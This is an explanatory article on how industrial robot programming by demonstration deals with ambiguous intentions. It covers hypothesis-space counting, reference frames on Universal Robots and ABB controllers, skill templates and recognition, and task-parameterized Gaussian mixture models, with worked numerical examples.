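# How industrial robotics handles tasks that demonstrations underspecify

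## What a demonstration leaves open

Programming by demonstration, also called learning from demonstration, means teaching a robot a task by showing it the task instead of writing code. Barekatain, Habibi and Voos (2024), in *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing*, attribute manufacturers' interest in it to a shift from mass production towards small batches of varied products. Each new product requires reprogramming the robots, which conventionally takes a specialist, but a worker who knows the job could show it to the robot directly.

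A task is underspecified when the demonstrations fit more than one intention. In *On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Bensch and Hellström imagine a robot in a room of red, blue and green balls and cubes. The teacher wants the robot to collect the balls, steers it by remote control to a green ball and closes its gripper. This one correct example fits at least four instructions: grip green balls, grip any ball, grip any green object, or grip any object. Nothing in the recording favours one of these over the others.

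### Ways of showing a robot a task

The simplest method is to record waypoints, individual positions that the robot then moves through in order. The worker uses a handheld control panel, called a teach pendant, to move the arm to each position and store it.

In kinesthetic teaching, a worker moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while its joint sensors record the motion. This needs no equipment beyond the robot, and the worker can demonstrate complicated movements without thinking about coordinates. It works poorly with large or heavy arms, and it is unsafe for tasks that involve fast movements or hazardous materials. It is still the most common method in assembly work, accounting for 41% of the approaches in a review cited by *ATG-MoE* (2026), a paper on teaching robots assembly skills.

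In teleoperation, the teacher controls the arm remotely with a joystick or similar device. The set-up costs more and the teacher has to learn to use it, but the teacher can stand clear of the machine. Teleoperation also gives a cleaner record of force, because when a person pushes the arm by hand, the joint readings mix that push with the contact force between tool and workpiece. Barekatain and colleagues therefore recommend it for tasks such as tight insertions, where the right force matters as much as the right path.

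A person can also do the job while cameras or motion-capture equipment record it. This is the easiest method for the teacher, but it is the hardest for the software, which has to translate hand movements into gripper movements. Barekatain and colleagues report that this method is uncommon in manufacturing.

*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared hand guiding, a joystick and hand gestures on the same three tasks. Eight people, most of them new to hand guiding, recorded 168 demonstrations, and the robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times. The joystick was best for picking up a peg, with 99% of replays succeeding, compared with 88% for hand guiding. Hand guiding was best for touching a measuring probe to a point (83%) and wrapping a cable around a fixture (58%). It was also much faster, taking about 24 seconds for a cable demonstration, while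 the other two methods each took more than a minute. The cable result conflicts slightly with the advice to teach contact tasks remotely, though wrapping a cable probably depends more on the path than on exact force.

### Replaying and generalizing

Vanc and colleagues replayed each recording under the same conditions in which the participant had made it. Most failures were handling errors, such as a loose grasp or a badly aligned probe, and few came from a misunderstanding of the goal. A replay test is unlikely to reveal many errors in how a robot interprets the goal, because the robot can repeat a movement in an unchanged scene without any information about its purpose.

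A demonstrated position can be described in more than one way, and the choice matters once the scene changes. Suppose a part lies in a fixture, the clamp or cradle that holds it still while the robot works on it. A worker guides the gripper to the part and stores the position. The robot can compute from its joint angles that this point is, for example, 600 millimetres in front of its base. The same point is also 20 millimetres above one corner of the fixture. Each description uses a different frame, a coordinate system attached to something such as the robot's base, a fixture or a part. Both descriptions lead the gripper to the same place while the fixture stays bolted down. If somebody shifts the fixture 50 millimetres to the left, the first description leads the gripper to where the part used to be, while the second, measured from the fixture's new position, still leads it to the part.

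Here the fixture's frame was the right one. If the worker had been teaching the arm to park out of a colleague's way, the base's frame would have been right, and the stored position could have been identical. A single recording fits both frames. An engineer can choose the frame by hand in advance, and some learning methods try to infer it from what stays constant over several demonstrations.

Billing and Hellström (2010), in *A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration*, use "generalize" only for repeating a demonstrated behaviour under conditions that differ from those of the demonstration. In their example, an arm moves across a table and stops above a green cube. The path may matter, or only its end. They identify following the recorded path with the traditional way of programming industrial arms. If only the end matters, it may be a fixed spot on the table, a certain distance from where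 the arm started, or wherever the cube is. If the cube is the target, a red cube or a green object of another shape might also do.

That tradition avoids the question of intention, but even a minor change in the surroundings forces the worker to record the whole sequence again, with a pendant or by hand, as *Semantic learning from keyframe demonstration using object attribute constraints* (2024) describes. Programming by demonstration is meant to spare the worker this repetition, but it can do so only if the robot carries over the right features of the recording to the new scene.

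### Counting the possible intentions

Bensch and Hellström measure ambiguity by counting the intended tasks that still fit everything the teacher has shown. They call each combination of property values an instance, so two shapes and three colours give 2 × 3 = 6 instances, from "red cube" to "green ball". An intention, which they call a hypothesis, is the set of instances that the teacher would be content to see the robot grip. "Any ball", for example, is the set of the three balls. The hypothesis space contains all the hypotheses still under consideration, and its size is the ambiguity.

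If any non-empty set of instances can be an intention, six instances give 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible intentions. Many are odd, such as "a blue cube or a red ball", but nothing has ruled them out. Adding one property with four possible values raises the number of instances to 24 and the number of possible intentions to 16,777,215.

There are far fewer possible intentions if each property is either fixed at one value or ignored. Shape then has three settings (cube, ball, any) and colour has four (red, blue, green, any), which makes 3 × 4 = 12.

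For each property, the robot keeps a list of possible settings. After each demonstration, it deletes every setting that does not cover the value it has just seen. Multiplying the lengths of the lists gives the number of intentions that remain. A green ball removes "cube" from the shape list and "red" and "blue" from the colour list. This leaves two settings in each list, so 2 × 2 = 4 intentions remain, the same four as at the beginning. If the teacher then grips a red ball, the robot also deletes "green". The colour list now contains only "any", while the shape list still contains "ball" and "any", so two intentions remain: any ball, and any object.

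The table applies the same rule to four hypothesis spaces that Bensch and Hellström discuss, with a blue ball as the last demonstration.

| What may count as an intention | At the start | After a green ball | After a red ball | After a blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of instances | 63 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Any set of shapes combined with any set of colours | 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Each property fixed or ignored | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
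| One exact shape and colour | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that treats all intentions as equally possible can only memorize which objects it has seen gripped, and cannot generalize to others. In the top row, each new kind of object halves the number of hypotheses. After the green and the red ball, 16 remain, and exactly half of them include the blue ball, so the robot has no more reason to grip a blue ball than to pass it by. The same holds for every other object it has not yet seen gripped.

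In the third row, two demonstrations are enough for the robot to generalize to blue balls it has never handled, because both intentions that still fit the demonstrations include them. The robot in the bottom row fails in the opposite direction because its hypotheses are too narrow. Each allows only one exact shape and colour, so the robot is certain after one demonstration, and the second, though correct, rules out its only remaining hypothesis.

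### Why more correct demonstrations do not settle it

The third row stops at two, however many balls the teacher grips. A demonstration can only rule out hypotheses that it contradicts. A correct demonstration is, by definition, an instance of what the teacher intends, and any broader hypothesis covers that instance too. "Any object" covers every ball, so gripping a ball can't rule it out. Correct demonstrations alone can never rule out a hypothesis that covers everything the intended one does and more, whatever the objects or the number of properties.

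Demonstrations can show that a property is free to vary, but not that it must stay the same. If the teacher grips a single red ball, that rules out the hypothesis "green balls only". Bensch and Hellström give the example of a robot that can distinguish 100 colours and a teacher who wants it to grip only green balls. Even if the teacher grips green balls all day, the robot cannot rule out hypotheses that allow any of the other 99 colours. Similarly, a factory worker can show that a fixture may stand in various places by moving it between recordings. The worker cannot show in this way that a part must never go in upside down, because every good recording has it the right way up, and so does every recording by someone who does not care which way it goes in.

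Several other problems are also called ambiguity, but better data can fix them. A poor camera may record green as blue, which a better camera would correct. An obstacle may block the robot's view of something the teacher can see, so that demonstrations that differ for the teacher look identical to the robot. Teachers are inconsistent from one attempt to the next, and recordings made by hand contain hand tremor; more demonstrations and some smoothing help with both. These fixes do not solve the ball problem because, as Bensch and Hellström point out, even a human observer with excellent eyesight could not be certain what someone gripping a green ball intends.

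Careless teaching is harder to classify. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person cares how far the cup stays from a laptop but, busy keeping the cup upright, passes the laptop at varying distances. The fault is in the data, since more careful demonstrations would show that the distance matters. But the robot cannot tell from the recordings that it needs better ones, because the variation looks just like that of a teacher who has no preference.

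### Preference, feedback and restriction

Correct demonstrations cannot rule out the broader hypotheses, so another method is needed. The robot can rank some of the remaining hypotheses above others, the teacher can provide another kind of information, or the designer can exclude certain hypotheses from the start.

A common approach is to prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. It favors "green balls" over a contrived alternative such as "green, white, blue or brown balls". It helps less with the two rules left over from the example, because "any object" is, if anything, the simpler one.

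A more useful preference comes from the psychology of concept learning. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum assumes that a teacher draws examples at random from the intended set. If a set h has |h| members and contains all n examples, the probability of drawing those examples from it is 1/|h|ⁿ, so each new example favours smaller sets that fit over larger ones. "Any ball" has three members and "any object" has six, so each ball doubles the odds in favour of "any ball". Starting from even odds, "any ball" is favoured 4 to 1 after two balls and 1,024 to 1 after ten. Ten balls in a row would be a strange coincidence if the teacher were drawing from all six objects.

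People seem to reason this way. When Tenenbaum told eight subjects that 60, 80, 10 and 30 satisfied a hidden rule, they settled on multiples of ten, although multiples of five fit equally well. When the rival hypotheses are nearly the same size, the preference for the narrower one builds more slowly, and in a task with overlapping rectangles it took around fifty examples. Teaching a robot a tolerance in millimetres by showing it good parts might likewise take a discouraging number of examples.

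The preference is also only as reliable as the assumption about the teacher. If the bench had held only balls, the worker would have gripped a ball under either intention, so ten demonstrations with balls would be no coincidence and would not change the odds.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) deals with part of this by comparing what the demonstrator did with what else the scene allowed. Its system uses an AI model trained on images and text to propose possible intentions, written as short programs, and a motion planner to score how sensible the demonstration would have been under each. A detour counts as evidence of a purpose only if a more direct route was open. Keeping a mug upright while moving it to a coaster is strong evidence that the demonstrator meant to, because few of the easy ways to put it there would keep it upright. On a real arm with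 four long sorting and tidying tasks, the system recovered the intention from one demonstration in 75% of trials, which amounts to three of the four tasks, and picked the wrong intention for the other. Its plans then met the demonstrator's goal in 42% of new scenes, and in 57% after three demonstrations. Without the scoring, it never recovered the intention, which suggests that its success depended mostly on the scoring, though four tasks are few.

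A teacher who knows that the learner has to guess the goal can choose demonstrations that distinguish it from other goals. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports that artificial teachers trained to do this made the goal easier to infer when demonstrations were few. Here too, the learner's preference for one goal over another rests on the assumption that the teacher is trying to be clear.

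Feedback can rule out interpretations that no number of correct demonstrations could, because it can show the robot what the teacher does not want. If the robot reaches for a cube and the teacher says no, the robot can discard "any object", which leaves only "any ball". The robot can also ask before it acts. *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection* (Franzese, Celemin and Kober, 2021) describes a method in which the robot asks a person when a recorded goal could belong to more than one frame.

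Designers can reduce ambiguity before any demonstration by restricting what the robot can infer. One restriction is to allow each property only to be fixed or ignored, but this makes "a blue or green ball" impossible to express, which is a loss if that is what the teacher wants. A blunter one is to remove the colour sensor, so that the robot cannot treat colour as relevant. Bensch and Hellström observe that builders usually fit a robot with only the sensors its task requires, so the question of whether a property matters seldom comes up. This helps less as the robot's range of tasks widens, because a robot that must learn many tasks needs many sensors, and most of what they register will be irrelevant to any one task.

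## Fixing the meaning before the demonstration

In ordinary factory programming, the person who records a waypoint also specifies its frame, so the robot does not have to work out what the position refers to. The controller, the computer that drives the arm, stores the coordinates in that frame. If the frame later moves, the controller computes the new target from the same coordinates.

### Waypoints with a stated frame

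Universal Robots, a Danish maker of cobots (robot arms sold for work near people), uses the word "feature" for a frame that the user defines. A feature can be a point, a line or a plane, and a plane suits a fixture or a table. On the company's e-Series arms, a worker sets one up from the teach pendant:

1. Fit a pointed tool and enter the position of its tip relative to the end of the arm, so that the controller can calculate where the tip is.
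2. In the installation settings, add a plane and touch three points on the fixture with the tool. The first sets the origin, the second the direction of one axis and the third the tilt of the plane.
3. In the program, add a movement command and pick the new plane from its feature menu. Unless the worker changes this setting, the controller uses the robot's base.
4. Guide the arm to each position and store it as a waypoint under that command.

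One program can contain several such commands. The positions above the fixture go under a command that refers to the plane, and the position where the arm waits to stay out of a colleague's way goes under one that refers to the base.

On ABB's conventional industrial arms, the equivalent is the work object, which the programmer names in each movement instruction. It contains two nested frames, for example one for a table and one for a fixture on that table. If somebody moves the table, an engineer only has to correct the outer frame.

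A program can also change a frame while it runs. A contributor to *Edit existing feature*, a thread on the Universal Robots user forum, explains that a feature normally keeps its value until someone teaches it again, but that a program can also treat it as a variable and, for example, raise it by 20 millimetres with one line of code. A program could use a camera's measurement to correct the frame in this way before every cycle. A person would still have chosen the fixture's frame as the one to correct.

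### When the fixture moves

Suppose one corner of a fixture lies 300 mm in front of the robot's base and 200 mm to the left, and the fixture's edges run parallel to the base's axes. A worker stores the positions of the corner, a point A 400 mm forward of it, and a point B 400 mm to its left. Then a pallet truck bumps the fixture, shifting the corner 10 mm forward and turning the fixture 2 degrees anticlockwise about that corner.

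If a point has the coordinates (u, v) in the fixture's frame, its coordinates in the base's frame are

x = x₀ + u cos θ − v sin θ
y = y₀ + u sin θ + v cos θ

where (x₀, y₀) is the position of the corner and θ is the angle of the fixture. The bump changes x₀ from 300 to 310 and θ from 0 to 2 degrees. It leaves u and v as they were.

| Point | Fixture's frame (mm) | Base's frame, before | Base's frame, after | Error if stored relative to the base |
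|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | (0, 0) | (300, 200) | (310.0, 200.0) | 10.0 mm |
| A | (400, 0) | (700, 200) | (709.8, 214.0) | 17.0 mm |
| B | (0, 400) | (300, 600) | (296.0, 599.8) | 4.0 mm |

The rotation alone moves A and B by 2 × 400 × sin 1° ≈ 14 mm each. At A this movement is at right angles to the 10 mm shift, so the total error grows, while at B it points almost directly against the shift, so the two mostly cancel. No single offset corrects all three points, and the gripper arrives at each one 2 degrees askew. A worker who stored the points relative to the base must teach each one again, but one who stored them in the fixture's frame can correct them all, however many there are, by touching the three reference points again.

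An accurate correction depends on accurate measurement. In *Change Plane Feature during program run execution*, another thread on the same forum, a user who measures pallets with a blunt tool recommends placing the three points at least a metre apart. Wider spacing reduces the rotation caused by a measurement error. If the second point is a distance d from the first and is off sideways by e, the frame turns by about e/d radians, which shifts a waypoint 400 mm away by about 400e/d mm. A half-millimetre error therefore shifts the waypoint by 2 mm when the points are 100 mm apart and by 0.2 mm when they are a metre apart. Few fixtures are a metre long, so a job with tight tolerances needs a sharper pointer.

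The same user warns that the controller always interprets relative movements, such as "100 mm forward from here", in the base's frame. If the fixture turns 2 degrees, that movement ends about 3.5 mm to one side of its target, even when all the program's other waypoints follow the fixture.

Specifying a frame also accounts only for changes that somebody foresaw. Defining positions relative to the fixture, for example, does not help if the part slips inside the fixture. And because the robot's base is the default frame, a worker who never opens the feature menu uses the base frame without noticing that there was a choice.

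### Skills with slots to fill

With waypoints, the worker has to choose a frame for every group of positions. A skill is a ready-made robot action, such as pick or insert, with a fixed list of values to fill in. The expert who writes the skill chooses the frames once for everyone who uses it. In a pick skill, for example, the expert has already described the approach and the grasp relative to the object, so the user only has to name the object.

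*Unifying Skill-Based Programming and Programming by Demonstration through Ontologies* (Eiband, Lay and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind at the German Aerospace Center. Its programs are lists of skills with their values. To add a pick, the user chooses it from an on-screen library and selects an object type such as "housing", which took five clicks and about seven seconds. The menu shows only objects that are in the workcell (the robot and its immediate surroundings) and not already assigned to another step. The system gets the object's position and the right way to grasp it from a database.

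This is an extreme form of the restricted hypothesis spaces described earlier. If the only slot is the type of object, the robot cannot infer that colour matters.

Some values are awkward to enter on a screen, such as the path and forces needed to slide a motor into its housing. The user can demonstrate the step instead. The system then has to match the demonstration to a skill and extract the values for that skill's slots.

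### Recognizing a skill from a demonstration

*Intuitive Robot Programming with Force-based Skills and Task Structures* (Eiband, 2024) describes a system that recognizes eight skills involving contact: touch, press, press-and-slide, contour (following the outline of an object), turn, insert, hand-over and push. The worker guides the arm by hand while it records its motion and the gripper's state, and a sensor between the arm and the tool records force and torque.

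The software first uses force and torque thresholds to split the recording into stretches with and without contact. It ignores breaks in contact shorter than a quarter of a second, because people struggling with the weight of the arm tend to lift the tool off by accident. For each stretch of contact, it then computes 30 quantities, including the duration, the straightness of the path, the mechanical work done and how often the flow of energy between the robot and its surroundings reverses.

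Eiband designed these quantities to stay much the same regardless of where the demonstration takes place, how large it is and which part of the tool makes contact. For example, the system should recognize an insertion at either end of the bench. The location still matters for carrying out the skill, but the system uses it only later, when it fills the slots.

A standard classifier, trained on about 400 labelled contacts, then picks the most likely skill. The screen shows its choice, and the worker can carry on or select another from a list sorted by likelihood.

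The classifier correctly identified 96% of the contacts in recordings held back from training. It also recognized an insertion with a thinner cylinder and a shallower hole than any in its training data. People who watched videos of the same eight skills got 88% right, without the force measurements the classifier had. The classifier's errors were concentrated in a few skills. It recognized only 73% of contour movements and 62% of pushes, and mistook most of the rest of these for press-and-slide. With all eight skills weighted equally, its accuracy is also about 88%, so the 96% is probably partly due to the easier skills being more common in the data.

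The names of the skills also mattered, because a worker can correct the classifier only if the names make clear what the robot will do. In an earlier test, press-and-slide was called "slide", and 14 of 26 people confused it with "push". After Eiband renamed it, 2 of 10 people confused them.

The system accepts any label the worker doesn't correct. This saves the worker effort when the classifier is right, but if the worker overlooks a wrong label, the wrong skill goes into the program and the system saves the mislabeled example for future training.

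### Filling the slots

Once the system has a skill, it takes the skill's parameter values from the same recording. In one of the experiments by Eiband and colleagues, a user demonstrated inserting a motor into a housing. The system found the first moment of contact and discarded the path before it, except for the end point. It stored that point relative to the housing, so that a motion planner could compute a new collision-free approach each time. From first contact onwards, it kept both the demonstrated path and the demonstrated forces. The skill itself specified that the gripper should then open and withdraw in a straight line. The robot then inserted a motor into a second housing in a different place, without another demonstration.

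In the other experiment, the robot had to find the next part in a partly filled storage tray. The user touched one part with the gripper, which took 4.52 seconds. A single touch does not show which direction to search in, so an earlier version of the method needed several demonstrations to infer it. The newer system uses the designer's knowledge of the tray instead. It gets the direction by fitting a line through the known storage places in the database and takes only the line's position from the demonstration.

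Those times come from single laboratory demonstrations, but a related system from the same centre has been tested with 21 people. In *Intuitive Task-Level Programming by Demonstration through Semantic Skill Recognition*, Steinmetz, Nitsch and Stulp (2019) had experts label each skill with its conditions and effects. A pick might require an empty gripper beforehand and leave an object in it afterwards. The system compares these labels with what happens during the demonstration. In the test, it greatly reduced programming time and mental load compared with assembling skills on a screen, and the resulting programs were as good or better. Mayershofer, Lehner and colleagues (2023) built on this method in *Task-Level Programming by Demonstration for Mobile Robotic Manipulators through Human Demonstrations* to let novices program arms on mobile bases.

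The gains in the user test are large, but the test compared two ways of filling in skills that experts had already written. It does not show whether skills work better than plain waypoints, and it leaves out the hours spent building the library.

### What templates make possible and what they rule out

The main benefit of both methods is that a person can check the program before the arm moves. An engineer can see which frame a waypoint uses, and a worker can read "pick motor, insert into housing". This matters because demonstrating a task does not by itself show the teacher what the robot has learned. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) cites a study in which people who taught a robot by hand grew tired and did not adequately understand what it had learned, and recommends combining demonstrations with named, task-level steps. A program built from such steps is also predictable, because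 the same skill with the same values goes through the same steps.

The drawback of fixing the meaning in advance is that someone must foresee every feature that will matter. Before a user can select "housing" in a menu, a designer has to enter the housing and a workable grasp into the database. A demonstration can supply a missing grasp, but only because the designer built the skill to accept one.

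A demonstrator's intention is lost if the skill has no parameter for it. For example, a worker demonstrating the motor insertion might steer the motor in a wide curve around a freshly painted edge. The system that Eiband and colleagues describe would recognize an insertion and extract correct values for it, but it would discard the curve because it plans its own approach up to the first contact. Unless the database marks the painted edge as something to avoid, the planner may take the motor straight past it. More demonstrations would not help, because the skill has no parameter for the detour they share.

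A designer can write a general rule for relevance instead of writing each skill by hand. In *Symbolic representation of what robots are taught in one demonstration*, Zanchettin (2023) describes a robot's gripper placing a green cylinder on two neighbouring cubes, while a pyramid stands on another cube nearby. The software lists the relations between the objects before and after the demonstration and treats the changes as the effects of the skill. Here, the effects are that the cylinder is on the cubes and the gripper no longer holds it.

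The conditions for using the skill are harder to extract, because anything that was true beforehand could be a condition. If the robot kept them all, it would stack a cylinder only when a pyramid was standing on a cube. Zanchettin's rule keeps only relations between objects that were involved in a change. This drops the condition about the pyramid but keeps the requirement that the two cubes be close together. The software also replaces the objects with their types, so the skill applies to any cylinder and any two neighbouring cubes.

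The rule produces a sensible result here from one demonstration, but it would produce the same result if the teacher had wanted only green cylinders. It can also include accidental changes. Zanchettin points out that if somebody else moves an object during the demonstration, the change may have nothing to do with the skill, and that only further information, such as new demonstrations or a person's input, can correct the error.

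Some researchers let users extend the templates. *Programming Manipulators by Instructions* (2024) proposes that experts design a minimal set of basic skills and that users turn finished tasks into new skills. The experts then don't have to foresee every task, but a combination of skills still cannot express a feature that none of them has a slot for. *Semantic Robot Programming by Demonstration and Natural Language Instruction* (Lu, 2026) combines a single filmed demonstration with an instruction in ordinary language. The software takes the order of the actions, the objects and their spatial relations from the instruction, and the movement from the film. The user can state some of what the demonstration leaves open, but only for pick-and-place tasks.

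### Choosing between waypoints, skills and learned movements

The third option is to let the robot learn a movement from demonstrations and work out for itself which of its features to keep.

| | Waypoints | Skills | Learned movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable when | The scene is fixed, or moves as one piece that someone can measure | The job matches existing skills and the database covers the objects | The path or force is hard to describe, or must adapt to several moving objects |
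| Work beforehand | Measuring each frame | Writing skills and modelling the workcell | Choosing a learning method and testing it in new scenes |
| Work for a new product | Recording the positions again | Filling in new values | Giving new demonstrations |
| Typical mistake | The worker picks the wrong frame | The skill has no slot for something that matters | The robot keeps the wrong feature |

For a machine that loads the same part all year, few methods work better than waypoints in the fixture's frame. Building a skill library is worthwhile when products change often but the actions stay the same, because the effort is then spread over many jobs. A learned movement makes most sense for the part of a job that a worker can do easily but cannot put into numbers.

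Barekatain and colleagues explain that in a tight insertion, the arm has to yield when the part touches the edge of the hole. The usual method requires an arm that can control the torque in its joints. Many industrial arms are stiff and control only position, so they need an added force sensor and a different control method. For a factory that already owns such arms, the cost of teaching contact tasks by demonstration includes the sensor.

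Cost also affects how many demonstrations are realistic. In *Simplified Robot Programming by Kinesthetic Teaching with Limited Demonstration Data*, Iturrate San Juan argues that small firms with short production runs need robots that learn from one demonstration, using the sensors already in the arm. With only one demonstration, though, the frame has to come from a person or a template.

The choice can differ from step to step. Barekatain and colleagues recommend demonstrating a simple job in one go but splitting up one that has conditional steps, such as repositioning a part and trying again after a failed insertion. In the motor experiment, the user selected the tool change and the pick from the menu and demonstrated only the insertion. The tool change could not have been taught by hand, because nobody can reach the end of the arm while it is inside the tool holder. Eiband and colleagues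 say the choice also depends on the worker's preference and experience, and warn that their system does not advise users, so non-experts may choose an unsuitable method.

If a wrong guess could make the arm crush a part or break a tool, it is also worth stating the frame by hand, even where the robot could probably infer it, because an engineer can then check the frame before the first run.

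## Inferring which frame matters from variation

When a worker repeats a movement by hand, no two recordings are identical, and the differences can suggest what the movement depends on. If the hand always stops at the same distance from the fixture but its distance from the bin varies between recordings, the movement probably depends on the fixture rather than the bin.

*On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot* (Calinon, Guenter and Billard, 2007) presents a teaching method that infers which reference frame matters from how much the hand's position varies across demonstrations. In its example, a robot picks up a ball and drops it into a basket. The basket stays in place, but the ball starts somewhere else each time. The hand's position hardly varies relative to the ball at the grasp, or relative to the room at the drop. A robot that used only one of these reference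 frames throughout would miss either the ball or the basket.

In one experiment, an expert guided a small humanoid robot's arms seven times through grasping a bucket and carrying it to a fixed place. The software rescaled each recording to 100 time steps. During the grasp, around steps 30 to 50, the distance between the hands and the bucket was nearly the same in every recording. At the end, the path of the hands was nearly the same in every recording. When the robot reproduced the movement, it weighted each quantity by the inverse of its variance, so errors counted most where the recordings agreed.

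The task-parameterized Gaussian mixture model (TP-GMM), which Calinon explains in *A Tutorial on Task-Parameterized Movement Learning and Retrieval*, applies this idea to any set of frames. The software re-expresses the demonstrations in every candidate frame, fits a mixture of Gaussians to all these versions jointly, moves the Gaussians to where the frames are in the new scene, and multiplies them together.

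A person has to supply the candidate frames, which are those that might matter. These usually belong to objects involved in the task, but *The Art of Imitation* (2024) points out that they may also include the robot's own frame and a fixed frame for the room. The task parameters are the positions and orientations of these frames in the current scene.

### Describing each recording in every frame

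Suppose a robot has to take a part from a bin and put it into a fixture, and the candidate frames are those of the bin and the fixture. A recording is a series of hand positions measured from the robot's base. For each position ξ and each frame j, the software computes

Xⱼ = Aⱼ⁻¹ (ξ − bⱼ)

where bⱼ is the position of the frame's origin, Aⱼ is a matrix that describes the frame's orientation, and Xⱼ is the same hand position measured from that frame. Subtracting bⱼ moves the origin to the object, and multiplying by Aⱼ⁻¹ undoes the object's rotation. A controller does the reverse when it works out where a waypoint lies after somebody has shifted the fixture. With two candidate frames, every recording now exists in two versions.

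The software then summarizes the recordings with Gaussians, which are bell-shaped distributions. A Gaussian has a centre μ, the average position, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the positions scatter around the centre in each direction. A single Gaussian is too crude for a whole movement, so the model uses a mixture of several. Each component roughly covers one stretch of the movement, such as the reach into the bin, the grasp, the transfer or the placing. Each has a separate centre and covariance matrix in every frame, and a single weight, shared by all frames, for the proportion of the data it covers.

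The software fits the mixture by expectation-maximization, repeating two calculations until the results barely change. It first estimates how likely each recorded point is to belong to each component, multiplying the likelihoods from all the frames. It then recomputes every centre and covariance matrix, weighting each point by those estimates. With ten demonstrations and three candidate frames, fitting takes one to three seconds on a laptop.

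The frames have to share these estimates. If the software fitted each frame separately, the third Gaussian might cover the grasp in the fixture's frame but the transfer in the bin's frame, and multiplying the two would mix different stages of the task. *Learning and Sequencing of Object-Centric Manipulation Skills for Industrial Tasks* (2020) therefore rules out fitting the mixture independently for each frame.

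A few recordings give only a rough estimate of the scatter. If four recordings have a standard deviation of 2 mm, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.1 to 7.5 mm. The recordings can also coincide almost exactly in one frame by chance, which would give that frame enormous weight. Calinon therefore recommends either setting a minimum variance or adding a small constant to every variance.

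### Combining the frames in a new scene

When somebody rearranges the bench, each frame has a new origin bⱼ and a new orientation Aⱼ. The software moves every Gaussian along with its frame:

mⱼ = Aⱼ μⱼ + bⱼ
Sⱼ = Aⱼ Σⱼ Aⱼᵀ

Here μⱼ and Σⱼ are the centre and covariance matrix learned in frame j, mⱼ and Sⱼ are the same quantities measured from the robot's base in the new scene, and Aⱼᵀ is the transpose of Aⱼ. For each component there are now as many Gaussians as there are frames, and they generally disagree about where the hand should go. The software multiplies them, which produces a single Gaussian with covariance matrix S and centre m:

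S = (S₁⁻¹ + S₂⁻¹ + … + Sₙ⁻¹)⁻¹
m = S (S₁⁻¹ m₁ + S₂⁻¹ m₂ + … + Sₙ⁻¹ mₙ)

where n is the number of candidate frames. The inverse of a covariance matrix is called the precision. The formulas add up the precisions and then average the centres, weighting each by its precision.

The calculation is easy to follow along a single axis, where the precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation, here called the spread. Suppose the hand's end position has a spread of 2 mm relative to the fixture and 14 mm relative to the bin. In the new scene, the Gaussian from the fixture's frame has its centre at 200 mm and the one from the bin's frame at 260 mm. The precisions are 1/2² = 0.25 and 1/14² ≈ 0.0051, so

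m = (0.25 × 200 + 0.0051 × 260) / (0.25 + 0.0051) ≈ 201.2 mm

The spread of the result is 1/√0.2551, or just under 2 mm. The robot gives the fixture 98% of the weight because the recordings varied only one-seventh as much when measured from the fixture, without anyone having specified that the fixture mattered.

In *Generalized Task-Parameterized Skill Learning*, Huang, Silvério and colleagues (2017) prove for a close variant of the model that the product also solves a least-squares problem. In the example, the robot picks the position x that minimizes (x − 200)²/2² + (x − 260)²/14². A deviation from the fixture's prediction adds 49 times as much to this sum as an equal deviation from the bin's. The result is always a compromise in which even an irrelevant frame keeps some influence.

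In two or three dimensions, a frame can matter in one direction and very little in another. If a part has to line up with a slot but may enter at any height, the recorded positions vary widely in height but little from side to side. The Gaussian is then long and thin, and when the fixture turns, the term AⱼΣⱼAⱼᵀ rotates the Gaussian with it. The fixture's frame therefore determines the sideways position, while other frames determine the height.

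### From Gaussians to a continuous path

Because every component has its own covariance matrices, the balance between the frames can shift during the movement. At the grasp, the recordings vary little relative to the bin but widely relative to the fixture, so the bin's frame dominates. During placement, the fixture's frame dominates. In between, the recordings vary noticeably in both frames, and the path shifts gradually from one frame to the other. Calinon contrasts this with methods that pick a single frame for each segment of a movement.

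The arm still needs a position for every moment, and the mixture has only a few centres. Gaussian mixture regression supplies the rest. The software includes time as an additional dimension when it fits the mixture, so each component also has a centre in time and a covariance between time and position. Moving the objects leaves the time dimension unchanged. Along one axis, component i then gives a straight line,

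xᵢ(t) = mᵢ + (cᵢ/vᵢ)(t − τᵢ)

where mᵢ and τᵢ are its centres in position and time, vᵢ is its variance in time, and cᵢ is the covariance between time and position. The ratio cᵢ/vᵢ is therefore a speed. The path at time t is an average of these lines, in which each component counts in proportion to the probability that it accounts for that moment. One line fades out as the next fades in, which makes the path smooth.

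The regression also gives a covariance matrix for each moment, which estimates how much the hand may deviate at that point in the path. Calinon, Guenter and Billard chose regression over taking the mean and variance of the recordings at each time step, which would produce a jerky path and require storing far more numbers.

A time-based model requires the recordings to be synchronized. If a worker reaches the fixture half a second later in one recording than in the others, the hand is in a different place at the same time step, and the software records a difference in timing as a variation in position. Calinon notes that this version of the model often first requires dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the recordings until corresponding moments line up.

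### How far the model extrapolates

A more obvious way to adapt a movement is ordinary regression, in which the software learns from the demonstrations to predict the movement from the positions of the objects. Calinon tested this with four demonstrations of a movement between two objects, using Gaussian process regression, which is a different method from Gaussian mixture regression. It produced good paths for layouts between the demonstrated ones, but for layouts far outside them the paths collapsed towards an average of the demonstrations.

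Gaussian process regression starts from the average of the demonstrated outputs and adds a correction based on each demonstration. In the version Calinon used, the corrections shrink as the new layout gets further from the demonstrated ones, until only the average is left. Suppose a worker demonstrates the task with the fixture at 100, 200 and 300 mm, and the hand always stops at the fixture. If the fixture then moves to 1,000 mm, the regression may send the hand back towards the average, 200 mm. TP-GMM sends it to 1,000 mm, because the software moves the learned Gaussian along with the fixture.

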